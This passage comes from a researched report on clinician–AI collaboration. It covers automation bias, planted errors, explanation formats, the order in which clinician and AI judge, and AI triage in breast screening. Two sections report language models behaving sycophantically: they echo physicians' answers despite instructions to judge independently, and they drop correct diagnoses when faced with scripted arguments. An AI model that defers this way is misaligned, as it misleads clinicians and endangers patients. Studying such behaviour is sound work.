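The combined plan is slightly less precise than either original, but it leaves out much less. Combining plans helps when most errors are omissions and the two sides omit different things. Both conditions seem to hold for NOHARM, where omissions made up more than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors. Synergy should be easier to reach with plans than with diagnoses, because a plan can include both sides' contributions, while a doctor who adopts the AI's diagnosis has to drop their own.

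The calculation compares the combined plans with the advice GPT-5.4 gave in reply to the physicians' often brief questions. GPT-5.4 might have produced a better plan from the full case, and the calculation doesn't show whether the combined plans would beat that one too. It also leaves out cost, because the physicians who rated the actions considered only medical harm to the patient. In a real clinic, a doctor who ordered every test an AI mentioned would use up money and appointments that other patients need.

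### Why clinicians ignore good advice

Some clinicians never receive the AI's advice because they do not ask for it. In the NOHARM study, 29 physicians sent the assistant no messages. Others ask only a narrow question. A doctor who asks which antibiotic to use, for example, may never learn that the AI would also have recommended a kidney test.

Clinicians may discount good advice from an AI because they often cannot see how it reached its answer, whereas they know how they reached their own judgement. Some may also distrust advice simply because it comes from software. The NOHARM study cannot separate these causes, and a physician short of time may have read the AI's reply and copied down only part of it.

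### Planted errors

Clinicians who use AI more will also encounter more of its mistakes. The US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality notes that keeping a human in the loop relies on people to review effectively and consistently, and says they do not always do so.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians would follow wrong AI advice. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. They could consult their usual references and recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. Half of the physicians saw the recommendations unchanged, while the other half saw versions in which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three of the six cases. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training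 in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

Physicians who saw the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who saw the originals. The adjusted difference was −14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −19.7 to −8.3). Their first-choice diagnosis was also correct less often (76.1% of cases versus 90.5%). Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

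If the 14-point difference is an average over all six cases, the loss on the three with planted errors was probably about 28 points. But few clinicians would keep using a system that was seriously wrong half the time. If ordinary errors were just as misleading but occurred in one case in 20, they would lower the average score by only about 1.4 points.

The trial also had no group that worked without AI. It therefore shows that physicians do worse with bad AI advice than with good advice, but not whether they do worse with a sometimes faulty AI than with none.

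### When to defer, scrutinise or collaborate

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) replied that bad information from a colleague has the same effect. A doctor told by a trusted specialist that a scan shows a clot will usually act on it, and will be wrong if the specialist is. On this view, the trial shows physicians' usually sensible habit of acting on the information they receive, not a weakness peculiar to automation.

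Zwaan and colleagues argue that how closely clinicians scrutinise an AI's advice should depend on how well they perform relative to the AI. Their framework addresses when a clinician should defer to the AI, scrutinise its advice or collaborate with it.

Deferring to the AI makes most sense where it is clearly and consistently better than the clinician. The physicians in the CORA study, for example, would have scored higher by copying every one of the AI's answers. Scrutinizing its advice is more useful where the clinician is better, or where nobody has established how good the AI is. Collaboration can help most where each side contributes something the other lacks, as in the NOHARM plans, or where the clinician has examined the patient and the AI has only a typed summary.

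Comparing AI with a colleague is useful because it would be unreasonable to expect doctors to resist false information from software if they could not resist it from anyone else. Qazi and colleagues did not test advice from a colleague, though, so their trial does not show whether physicians would have followed it as readily. A fault in a popular model can also mislead thousands of doctors at once, far more than the few who would ask a mistaken colleague.

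A harder problem for the framework is that how well the AI performs relative to the clinician varies between patients. An AI can be better than a clinician on average but much worse for one group, such as older patients or women. A clinician who defers to the AI because of its average performance will make worse decisions for that group, unless something shows that the AI is unreliable for those patients.

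### Whether explanations reveal a biased model

Regulators have hoped that explanations would do this. The FDA, for example, has called for developers to make the logic of their AI models open to review by clinicians. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested the idea between April 2022 and January 2023 with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. The AI analysed chest X-rays.

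All the clinicians saw some predictions from a reasonably accurate model and some from a deliberately biased one. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction.

| AI advice | Change without heatmap | Change with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
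| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to an unaided accuracy of 73.0%. With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who did not, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have made no difference. Without heatmaps, a biased prediction lowered accuracy about four times as much as a standard one raised it. A clinician who saw both kinds would therefore be no more accurate than without AI if about one prediction in five came from the biased model.

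According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps showed the biased models responding to irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of patients over 80. But a heatmap shows only which parts of the image the model relied on. The clinician still has to recognise that those features are irrelevant and decide to discard the prediction, and a bright patch on a chest X-ray can easily be mistaken for a sign of disease.

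Many of the participants also had no reason to look for bias, since 66.7% did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The article quotes an editorial saying that time pressure would probably make such errors worse in practice.

Heatmaps may not add much even when the AI is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction, then to 88.5% with a visual explanation. The second increase could easily have been due to chance.

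### Explanations in words

An LLM can explain its answer in ordinary language, and a doctor can compare that explanation with the facts of the case. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation; a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification; or a step-by-step account of how the evidence led to a single diagnosis. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases, which included scans.

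| Advice | GPT-4 alone | Gain over no AI | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 points | 90.8% | 30.4% |

The figures for the list concern the diagnosis GPT-4 ranked first. The right-advice column covers cases where the advice and its explanation were both correct, and the wrong-advice column covers cases where both were wrong. Only the step-by-step format produced a gain clearly greater than chance would explain.

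Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot and override errors, but their figures only partly support this. Radiologists followed wrong advice much less often with step-by-step explanations than with lists, but no less often than with a plain diagnosis. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, which would have raised the radiologists' scores even if they had treated every format alike. The step-by-step format kept its advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy, but lost it in an analysis of only those cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three.

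The result for lists is more striking because doctors often write such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete and discourage doctors from thinking of a sixth. However, GPT-4's first choice was wrong in only seven of the 20 cases with lists, and its diagnosis was wrong in only four with step-by-step reasoning. Some of the difference could come from the particular cases it got wrong.

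### How individual radiologists weigh AI advice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) examined how radiologists combine an AI's estimates with their own. The AI read each chest X-ray and gave a probability for each possible finding. Professional radiologists read the X-rays with or without these predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history.

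The AI alone was more accurate than about two-thirds of the radiologists, but on average its predictions did not improve their assessments, whereas the clinical history did. AI assistance helped when the AI was confident that a finding was present or absent, and made assessments worse when the AI was uncertain.

The researchers compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who combines evidence by the rules of probability. Unlike that reader, the radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. They also treated the AI's estimate as independent of theirs, although both came largely from the same image.

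Suppose half of the patients in a group have pneumonia. For one patient in the group, the radiologist estimates a 30% chance of pneumonia and the AI estimates 90%. If the two estimates rest on separate evidence, the correct combined estimate is 79%. A radiologist who gives the AI's evidence half its proper weight would estimate 56%, and might not treat a patient who probably has pneumonia.

Now suppose the radiologist and the AI both estimate 70%. If they relied on separate evidence, their agreement would justify raising the figure to 84%. But if both are responding to the same shadow on the X-ray, the AI's estimate adds no new evidence, and a radiologist who raises the figure above 70% is overconfident.

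The same person can therefore under-rely on the AI in one case and over-rely on it in the next. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist than to a radiologist with AI assistance. That conclusion depends on the AI and the task, and the AI they tested is now old, but dividing cases this way is a serious alternative to showing every clinician every prediction.

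Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, tried to predict which of 140 radiologists would benefit from AI on 15 chest X-ray tasks. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI did not reliably predict the effect of assistance, and radiologists who were less accurate without AI did not consistently gain more. This differs from the pattern in reviews, where junior clinicians tend to gain most, so seniority may be a poor guide to which individuals should get AI. The AI's errors had a much clearer effect, lowering the radiologists' performance overall and on about half of the individual findings.

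### Remedies

Hospitals often respond to over-reliance with training, but the trials covered here provide little evidence on whether it works. The physicians who followed planted errors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had all taken the 20-hour course, so training is not enough to prevent the problem, though it may still help. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a randomised trial with 60 participants, also recruited only physicians with AI training. Testing the effect of training would require giving it to some physicians and not others. In the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians who used LLMs more than monthly gained 5 points from GPT-4 and the rest gained nothing, but the groups were too small for this to be strong evidence.

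Better evidence supports showing physicians how reliable the AI's advice is likely to be in the particular case. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 AI-trained physicians and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. As in the earlier trial, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a numerical accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average of ratings from three LLMs of different families.

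Physicians who saw both a benchmark accuracy figure and a case-by-case rating scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two together, so it cannot show which helped. The rating is the more likely cause, because a general accuracy figure does not help a physician decide which of six recommendations to doubt.

The cues might work less well on errors ChatGPT makes on its own. The researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's advice, and another LLM may detect those more easily than a mistake it would have made itself. If all the models got a hard case wrong, the light could be green beside the wrong answer, giving the physician more reason to accept it.

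Another approach is to correct the advice before the clinician sees it. Wu and colleagues had LLMs review one another's answers to the NOHARM cases. Plans improved when a strong model did the final review, and review by a different model raised scores 2.6 points more than self-review. Some combinations did worse than the best model alone, usually because a weaker model did the final review.

These remedies mostly address wrong advice. Clinicians also sometimes fail to use right advice, either because they never ask for it or because they read it and leave it out. For these cases, the NOHARM results suggest a different design, in which the AI reads the case without waiting for a question and the clinician accepts or rejects each recommendation. Wu and colleagues did not test this design, and it would add work to every consultation, including the many in which the clinician's own plan was already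 good enough.

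## Whether the clinician or the AI should judge first

In the trials by Goh and colleagues, physicians decided when to consult the AI. A hospital can instead require clinicians to see the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. The order matters because of anchoring, the tendency of a first opinion to pull later judgements towards it. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" before looking at an X-ray may look only for pneumonia.

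Anchoring also hides useful disagreement. Suppose a clinician and an AI each answer yes-or-no questions with 80% accuracy and make their mistakes independently. They agree in 68% of cases, and when they agree they are right 94% of the time. In the other 32%, each is right half the time, so those cases deserve a closer look. Now suppose the clinician sees the AI's answer first and adopts it in half the cases where they would have disagreed. The clinician is still 80% accurate, but disagreements fall to 16% of cases, and shared answers are right only 86% of the time.

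Judging first also has a drawback, because people are reluctant to reconsider a decision they have made. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a randomised experiment with trainee teachers, the researchers warn that committing to a first answer may also keep people from taking good advice.

### Anchoring among radiologists

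*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested both orders with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined the same 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, helped by an AI that flagged any finding it rated at least 60% likely. Eleven radiologists saw the flags together with the X-ray, and eight recorded their own findings before seeing the flags.

Radiologists who saw the AI's flags from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings, while those who judged first reported 65%. The flags had a clear effect near the 60% threshold. The first group reported 48% of findings that the AI rated just above 60%, but only 20% of those just below. Among those who judged first, the figures were 40% and 25%.

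On the findings with the most reliable reference diagnoses, radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately were more accurate than those who judged first when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). Overall accuracy was nearly the same in both groups. Radiologists who judged first took about as long as the others but made little use of the AI, revising only 5% of the findings on which they had disagreed with it.

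### A trial of both orders with GPT-4

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders using an LLM. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, each spent an hour on up to six vignettes. The cases and scoring came from the 2024 diagnosis trial by Goh and colleagues. The AI was a version of GPT-4 that the researchers customised with written instructions but did not retrain.

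| Step | AI first | AI second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The physician pastes in the case | The physician answers alone, using conventional references |
| 2 | The AI lists five diagnoses and seven next steps | The physician pastes in the case and those answers |
| 3 | The physician reviews the list and can open a synthesis | The AI gives its own analysis, then a synthesis |
| 4 | The physician can question the AI, then submits answers | The physician can question the AI, then keeps or revises the answers |

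The synthesis is a table of the diagnoses that the physician and the AI proposed. It shows who proposed each one and includes a brief comment on the evidence for and against it. Physicians can see where they and the AI disagree without comparing two lists.

Physicians scored 75% on average with conventional resources, 82% when the AI judged second and 85% when it judged first. The AI alone scored 87%. The gains over conventional resources were statistically significant both with the AI second (6.8 percentage points, 95% confidence interval 4.0 to 9.6) and with the AI first (9.9 points, 4.7 to 15). The 3-point difference between the two orders was not significant (−1.7 to 7.6), but the researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. The difference between the AI alone and the assisted physicians was also not significant, though the comparison included only 30 AI answers.

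Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts closest to a decision about treatment, were 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) when the AI went first. This is only suggestive, because it was a secondary result and came from a simpler test that did not account for each physician contributing several cases.

Cases took an average of 631 seconds with the AI first and 688 seconds with the AI second, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers left out six physicians who had not followed the instructions, all in the AI-second group.

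The 75% baseline was the average score of the AI-second physicians' first answers, not that of a separate control group, so part of their improvement could have come from reconsidering the case. They may also have put less effort into a first answer they knew they could revise.

A later trial gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 physicians diagnosed kidney disease cases from vignettes. Physicians in the AI group answered once before seeing GPT-5's suggestions and again afterwards. Their first answers included the right diagnosis among the top three in 25.4% of cases, compared with 37.2% for the control group, which had no AI help. After seeing the suggestions, the AI group reached 57.5%, which was 32 percentage points above its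 own first answers but only 20 above the control group.

Everett and colleagues credit their collaborative design for the improvement, since physicians in the Goh trial had gained only about 2 points from ordinary GPT-4 on the same vignettes. But training and experience with AI could explain the improvement more simply. A facilitator showed all the physicians how to paste in the whole case, so they did not depend on asking the right question. Only 8% were using AI for the first time, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. No group used the AI without access to the synthesis, so the trial cannot show how much the synthesis helped.

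### One case in both orders

One patient in the vignettes felt feverish and tired but had a temperature of 99.6°F (37.6°C), which is below the usual threshold for a fever. When the AI's analysis mentioned a fever, a physician in the AI-first group pointed out the mistake, and the AI corrected it.

The rest of this example is invented. Suppose the patient has inflamed arteries, but the AI ranks an infected heart valve first, partly because of the supposed fever. If the AI judges first, the physician reads about the infection before writing anything down. A careful physician checks the temperature, as the real participant did, but a hurried one may copy the infection and the fever into their own answer. The two answers then match, so comparing them doesn't reveal the problem.

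When the AI judges second, the physician has already written down inflamed arteries as the diagnosis and noted that there is no fever. The synthesis shows infection as the AI's suggestion, with fever as evidence, so the physician can settle the conflict by checking the patient's temperature. But if the physician had wrongly chosen infection at first, the mistake would be revealed only if the AI disagreed, and an LLM that has just read the physician's answer may not disagree.

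### When the AI follows the clinician

Researchers in the Everett trial instructed the AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but it did not do so reliably. They compared 29 cases from each group. The AI's list included all three of a physician's diagnoses in 3% of cases when the AI went first, and in 48% when it already had the physician's answers. Some physicians therefore had their own thinking repeated to them instead of getting a second opinion. This may have limited the AI-second group's performance, and it means the trial did not fully test independent opinions.

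*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with and without a clinician's reasoning. When an expert's reasoning included the right diagnosis, the models listed that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often, partly because they could copy it. When the reasoning omitted the right diagnosis, the models listed it 5.4 points less often on average. The rate fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o but hardly at all for the newer Gemini 3 Pro.

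Arguing with the AI does not necessarily reveal who is right. When GPT-4o had chosen the right diagnosis, a scripted argument for a plausible wrong one changed its answer 97% of the time, so its agreement was almost no evidence that the argument was correct. The versions of GPT-5 that reasoned at length changed right answers only 6% to 7% of the time, but they also accepted only about 27% of valid corrections.

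An easy remedy is to tell the AI that the clinician is unsure. This eliminated the 10-point loss that misleading reasoning caused in GPT-5, and good reasoning still helped. For models that agree too readily, Lopez and colleagues recommend asking for the AI's diagnoses before entering the clinician's. Software could get the AI's diagnoses in the background and hide them until the clinician has answered, so that neither opinion influences the other.

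Clinicians' opinions can still improve an AI's answer. Lam, Calvo Latorre and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, on 35 cases from Massachusetts General Hospital. According to HealthManagement's *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions*, the models put the right diagnosis first more often after receiving the combined suggestions of several physicians. A single physician's suggestions sometimes improved the answer and sometimes made it worse. Combined suggestions are more likely to include the right diagnosis and less likely to reflect one person's mistake. Few patients have several doctors working independently on their diagnosis, but staff could collect such suggestions at the conferences hospitals already hold about their hardest cases.

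### Fetal heart traces

During labour, there may be no time for separate opinions. Cardiotocography records the baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions, and staff watch the trace for signs that the baby is short of oxygen. In *Randomised study of human machine collaboration for cardiotocography interpretation during labour*, Ben M'Barek, Ben M'Barek and colleagues (2026) asked 211 midwives, obstetricians and residents to assess up to 100 recordings. Half the recordings were of babies born with unusually acidic blood, which can result from too little oxygen. For a random two-thirds of the recordings, the clinicians also saw a risk estimate from DeepCTG, a simple statistical model.

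With the estimate, clinicians were right in 61.4% of assessments, compared with 54.0% without it. They identified 61.7% of the affected babies instead of 49.3%, with no significant change in false alarms. They also disagreed with the model less often, in 32% of assessments instead of 41%. (The article's text swaps these two figures, but its totals show which is which.)

Most of this shift was towards correct advice. Based on the article's figures, the share of assessments in which only the model was correct fell from about 28% to 21%, while the share in which only the clinician was correct fell from 13% to 11%. The model alone still did better than assisted clinicians, except on the most severe cases, where the two did about equally well.

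No clinicians in this study judged before seeing the model's estimate, so it shows that simultaneous advice can help but can't show whether that order is better. Participants also learned after each case whether they had been right, which may have taught them when to trust the model. Better readings may not help babies. Ben M'Barek and colleagues cite INFANT, a randomised trial of an older computer system in over 47,000 women, which found no significant difference in harm to newborns.

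### Advice on request and unasked advice

A clinician has to stop work and write a question to ask for advice, and many physicians in the NOHARM study never asked. Fogliato and colleagues cite experiments that tried to make people think harder, for example by giving advice only on request. These measures reduced reliance on AI and improved performance, but people took longer. A question can also reveal the clinician's opinion, so asking an LLM "Could this be lupus?" may steer it towards lupus.

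Unrequested advice takes up attention even when it is useless. Penda Health's tool, AI Consult, marks its comments green, yellow or red to limit this distraction, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Suppose a clinician sees 40 patients a day and spends 20 seconds reading a comment on each, or about 13 minutes in total. If one comment in 20 changes a decision, the clinician spends nearly seven minutes reading for each changed decision, plus the time needed to pick up the interrupted task. That time would be well spent if the comment prevented a dangerous prescription, but not if it corrected the wording of a note.

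Software can take up less of a clinician's attention by commenting only when its answer differs from theirs. In an experiment reported in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people decided whether two photographs showed the same person and saw the AI's advice only if it contradicted their answer. They kept their correct answer in 84% of cases when the advice was wrong, and switched to the correct answer in 59% of cases when the advice was right.

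The AI's answer contradicted the clinician's in about 11% of cases when the AI was right and 74% when it was wrong. At those rates, an AI that was right nine times in ten would interrupt in about one case in six. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy with advice on every case, so the main gain was fewer interruptions. The lack of an interruption does not prove that the clinician is right, though, because the software also doesn't interrupt when it makes the same mistake.

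### Choosing an order

When the AI is clearly more accurate than the clinician and time is short, the evidence slightly favours showing its answer first. In the Everett trial, this led to better final diagnoses and next steps than having the clinician judge first, and took no longer. The review by Liu and colleagues also found larger gains when clinicians saw the AI's output together with the case. Anchoring on a more accurate source helps on average, but not for patient groups in which the AI is unreliable.

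It is safer for the clinician to judge first when nobody has established how well the AI performs locally, or following a wrong suggestion could do serious harm. In the kidney disease trial by Bentegeac and colleagues, only one of the 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The drawback was that physicians relied too little on the AI, failing to correct 93 of the 178 wrong answers for which GPT-5 had suggested the right diagnosis. Patients may also prefer this order. In the vignette experiments in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician assessed the case independently before seeing the AI's output.

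For a difficult diagnosis that can wait a few minutes, the most promising approach is for the clinician and the AI to judge the case independently before the software shows where they differ. The Everett trial came close to testing this, but the AI received the physician's answers before it had judged the case independently. Physicians in that trial spent more than ten minutes on a typical vignette whether they or the AI went first, so this approach makes most sense when a doctor would otherwise call a colleague.

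## Letting AI sort the cases: breast cancer screening

When an AI only advises, clinicians still look at every case. An AI can also sort the cases, so that clinicians spend most of their time where they can make the most difference. The chest X-ray study by Agarwal and colleagues lends some support to this approach, because the radiologists in it did a poor job of combining the AI's estimates with their own.

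Breast cancer screening suits this arrangement because nearly all mammograms are normal. Radiologists in the Swedish programme find cancer in about five of every 1,000 women. European guidelines still recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

### A rule for dividing cases

The AI gives each case a score, and a threshold determines how much human attention the case gets. One way to set the threshold is to compare costs. A case should go to a clinician if:

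expected cost of the AI's errors > expected cost of the clinician's errors + cost of the clinician's time

The expected cost of an error is its cost multiplied by the chance of making it. In an example with invented figures, a missed cancer costs $50,000, including the harm to the woman. The AI clears every scan below the threshold, so it misses any cancers among them. A radiologist would miss only 20% of those cancers, but would also recall 2% of healthy women for further tests, at $500 each. Reading a scan costs $10.

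| Expected cost per scan | Chance of cancer 1 in 5,000 | Chance of cancer 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| AI clears the scan | $10 | $250 |
| Radiologist reads the scan | $22 | $70 |
| of which missed cancers | $2 | $50 |
| of which false alarms | $10 | $10 |
| of which time | $10 | $10 |

The AI should clear a scan when the chance of cancer is below 1 in 2,000, and a radiologist should read it when the chance is higher, because the two options cost the same at that point. Under this rule, the AI clears the first scan and a radiologist reads the second. The threshold depends heavily on how bad people judge a missed cancer to be. If they put its cost at $500,000, the threshold falls to 1 in 20,000 and a radiologist should read both scans.

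Software can also learn when to accept the AI's score and when to defer to a clinician. An early example was CoDoC, which Google researchers published in 2023. It learned from past cases that included the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method called decision referral. The AI handles the scans it confidently classifies as normal or highly suspicious, and radiologists handle the rest. In a test on past scans, this method did better than either the radiologists or the AI alone.

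Giving every scan to the AI could be much worse than dividing the scans between the AI and radiologists. Vejborg (2026) describes a Danish simulation in which an AI alone read the scans of 114,421 women, with its threshold set to match the radiologists' sensitivity. The AI would have raised 5,825 false alarms, nearly three times the radiologists' 2,107.

Researchers sometimes choose thresholds to meet workload targets. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 review, describes a simulation in which researchers chose one cut-off to exclude about half of the scans and another so that the AI would send as many scans for joint discussion as pairs of radiologists had. Such targets are practical, but they don't show whether the time saved is worth the cancers missed.

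### How the Swedish trial sorted mammograms

The largest completed randomised trial of this approach is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which enrolled 105,934 women in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how it worked. In the AI group:

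1. Transpara 1.7, a commercial AI image reader, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Its makers had calibrated it so that about a tenth of scans would get each score.
2. Scans that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those that scored 10 went to two.
3. The radiologists could see the score as they read the scan. If it was 8 or higher, they then switched on marks showing suspicious areas and looked again.
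4. They cleared the woman, recalled her, or referred the scan to a meeting of two radiologists. They had instructions to recall women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

The radiologists therefore saw one part of the AI's output before judging and another part afterwards. Lång and colleagues deliberately showed them the risk score first, hoping to benefit from the bias it would cause. They expected radiologists to miss fewer cancers when they knew a scan was high-risk and to raise fewer false alarms when it was low-risk.

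An interim analysis of 39,996 women in the AI group shows how well the score separated the scans. The table leaves out 306 scans that the AI could not score.

| AI score | Scans | Radiologists per scan | Cancers found | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 1 in 5,077 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 1 in 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 1 in 14 |

The 7% of scans with the highest score contained 85% of the cancers that radiologists found. Cancer frequencies in the two lower bands are close to those of the two imaginary scans in the cost example. With that example's invented costs, nobody would need to read the scans that scored 1 to 7. MASAI used a more cautious design in which a radiologist read every scan. The table counts only cancers the radiologists found, so the true frequencies were somewhat higher.

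*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results for the whole trial. Radiologists in the AI group found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the other group, a 29% higher detection rate (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). The number of false alarms was almost equal, with 772 in the AI group and 765 in the other. The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the other group's 109,692.

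Most of that saving came from dropping the second radiologist, which any service could do without AI. But the AI evidently did more than make up for the missing radiologist. Lång and colleagues cite an analysis in which second readers found an additional 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women. On that estimate, one reader would find about 23 fewer cancers than two in a group of this size, whereas 76 more were found in the AI group.

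### Interval cancers

An interval cancer is a breast cancer that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years if no further round is due. Some were visible on the mammogram, but the radiologists missed them. Others were not visible or had not yet formed.

The interval cancer rate is a better test of screening than the number of cancers found, because a service can find more cancers by picking up harmless ones. It can lower its interval cancer rate only by finding tumours that would soon have been diagnosed anyway.

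Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, published the final results in January 2026.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the true effect of AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more. The trial succeeded because the worst plausible result, 18% more, was just within that margin.

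Many reports presented the result as a 12% reduction. The ecancer article *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* stated the reduction as an established effect of AI. Topol, a US cardiologist who argues for AI in all mammography, listed it among the trial's main findings. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gave the counts, 82 and 93, but no confidence interval.

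The counts are correct, but a difference of 11 cancers among nearly 106,000 women is weak evidence. If both methods missed cancers at the same rate, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 40% of the time. A trial would need well over half a million women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 12% reduction. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant.

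The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), fewer larger than 2 cm (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). It is encouraging that these differences all favor the AI group, but the categories overlap and each difference is small enough to be due to chance.

A modest reduction in interval cancers would be plausible. According to Lång and colleagues, about 20% to 30% of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram, so better reading could have caught perhaps 19 to 28 of the 93 in the comparison group. A reduction of 11 would be a good share of those. But a health service short of radiologists could justify using AI even without a reduction, because MASAI showed that radiologists could do 44% less reading without a large increase in missed cancers.

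### What interval cancers say about deaths

Interval cancers are generally more dangerous than cancers found at screening, so having fewer of them should mean fewer deaths, but the drop in interval cancers is only a rough guide to how many deaths are prevented. Fast-growing tumours are the most likely to appear between screens, and some would be dangerous even if radiologists found them earlier.

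The effect would also be small in absolute terms. Suppose the difference of 11 is real and, for illustration, that finding those cancers at screening saves one in five of the women who have them. That would be about two lives among 53,000 women. Researchers would need an enormous trial and many years of follow-up to detect it.

MASAI did not compare deaths, and its difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance. *Early Results of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer*, published in November 2025, found no direct evidence that AI in screening improves survival, and the final MASAI results do not change that. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*, however, reported that MASAI was the first demonstration that AI improves outcomes for patients with breast cancer.

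### Overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis is the detection of a real cancer that would never have harmed the patient. A woman with such a cancer may have surgery and radiotherapy she doesn't need, and neither she nor her doctor can know that. Researchers can estimate how often this happens only by comparing groups of women.

The MASAI trial gives some reason for concern about overdiagnosis. Randomisation should have put similar numbers of women with cancer in each group, but by the end of follow-up doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. The AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening and only 11 fewer afterwards. Chance may account for part of the gap, but without AI most of the additional cancers would probably not have been found during the follow-up period. Some were presumably slow-growing tumours that the next screen would have found, and finding them early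 may have helped, but others may never have caused harm.

The improvement in sensitivity needs the same caution. Sensitivity in the trial was the share of all diagnosed cancers that screening found (338 of 420 with AI and 262 of 355 without it), so each overdiagnosed cancer found by screening raised the figure.

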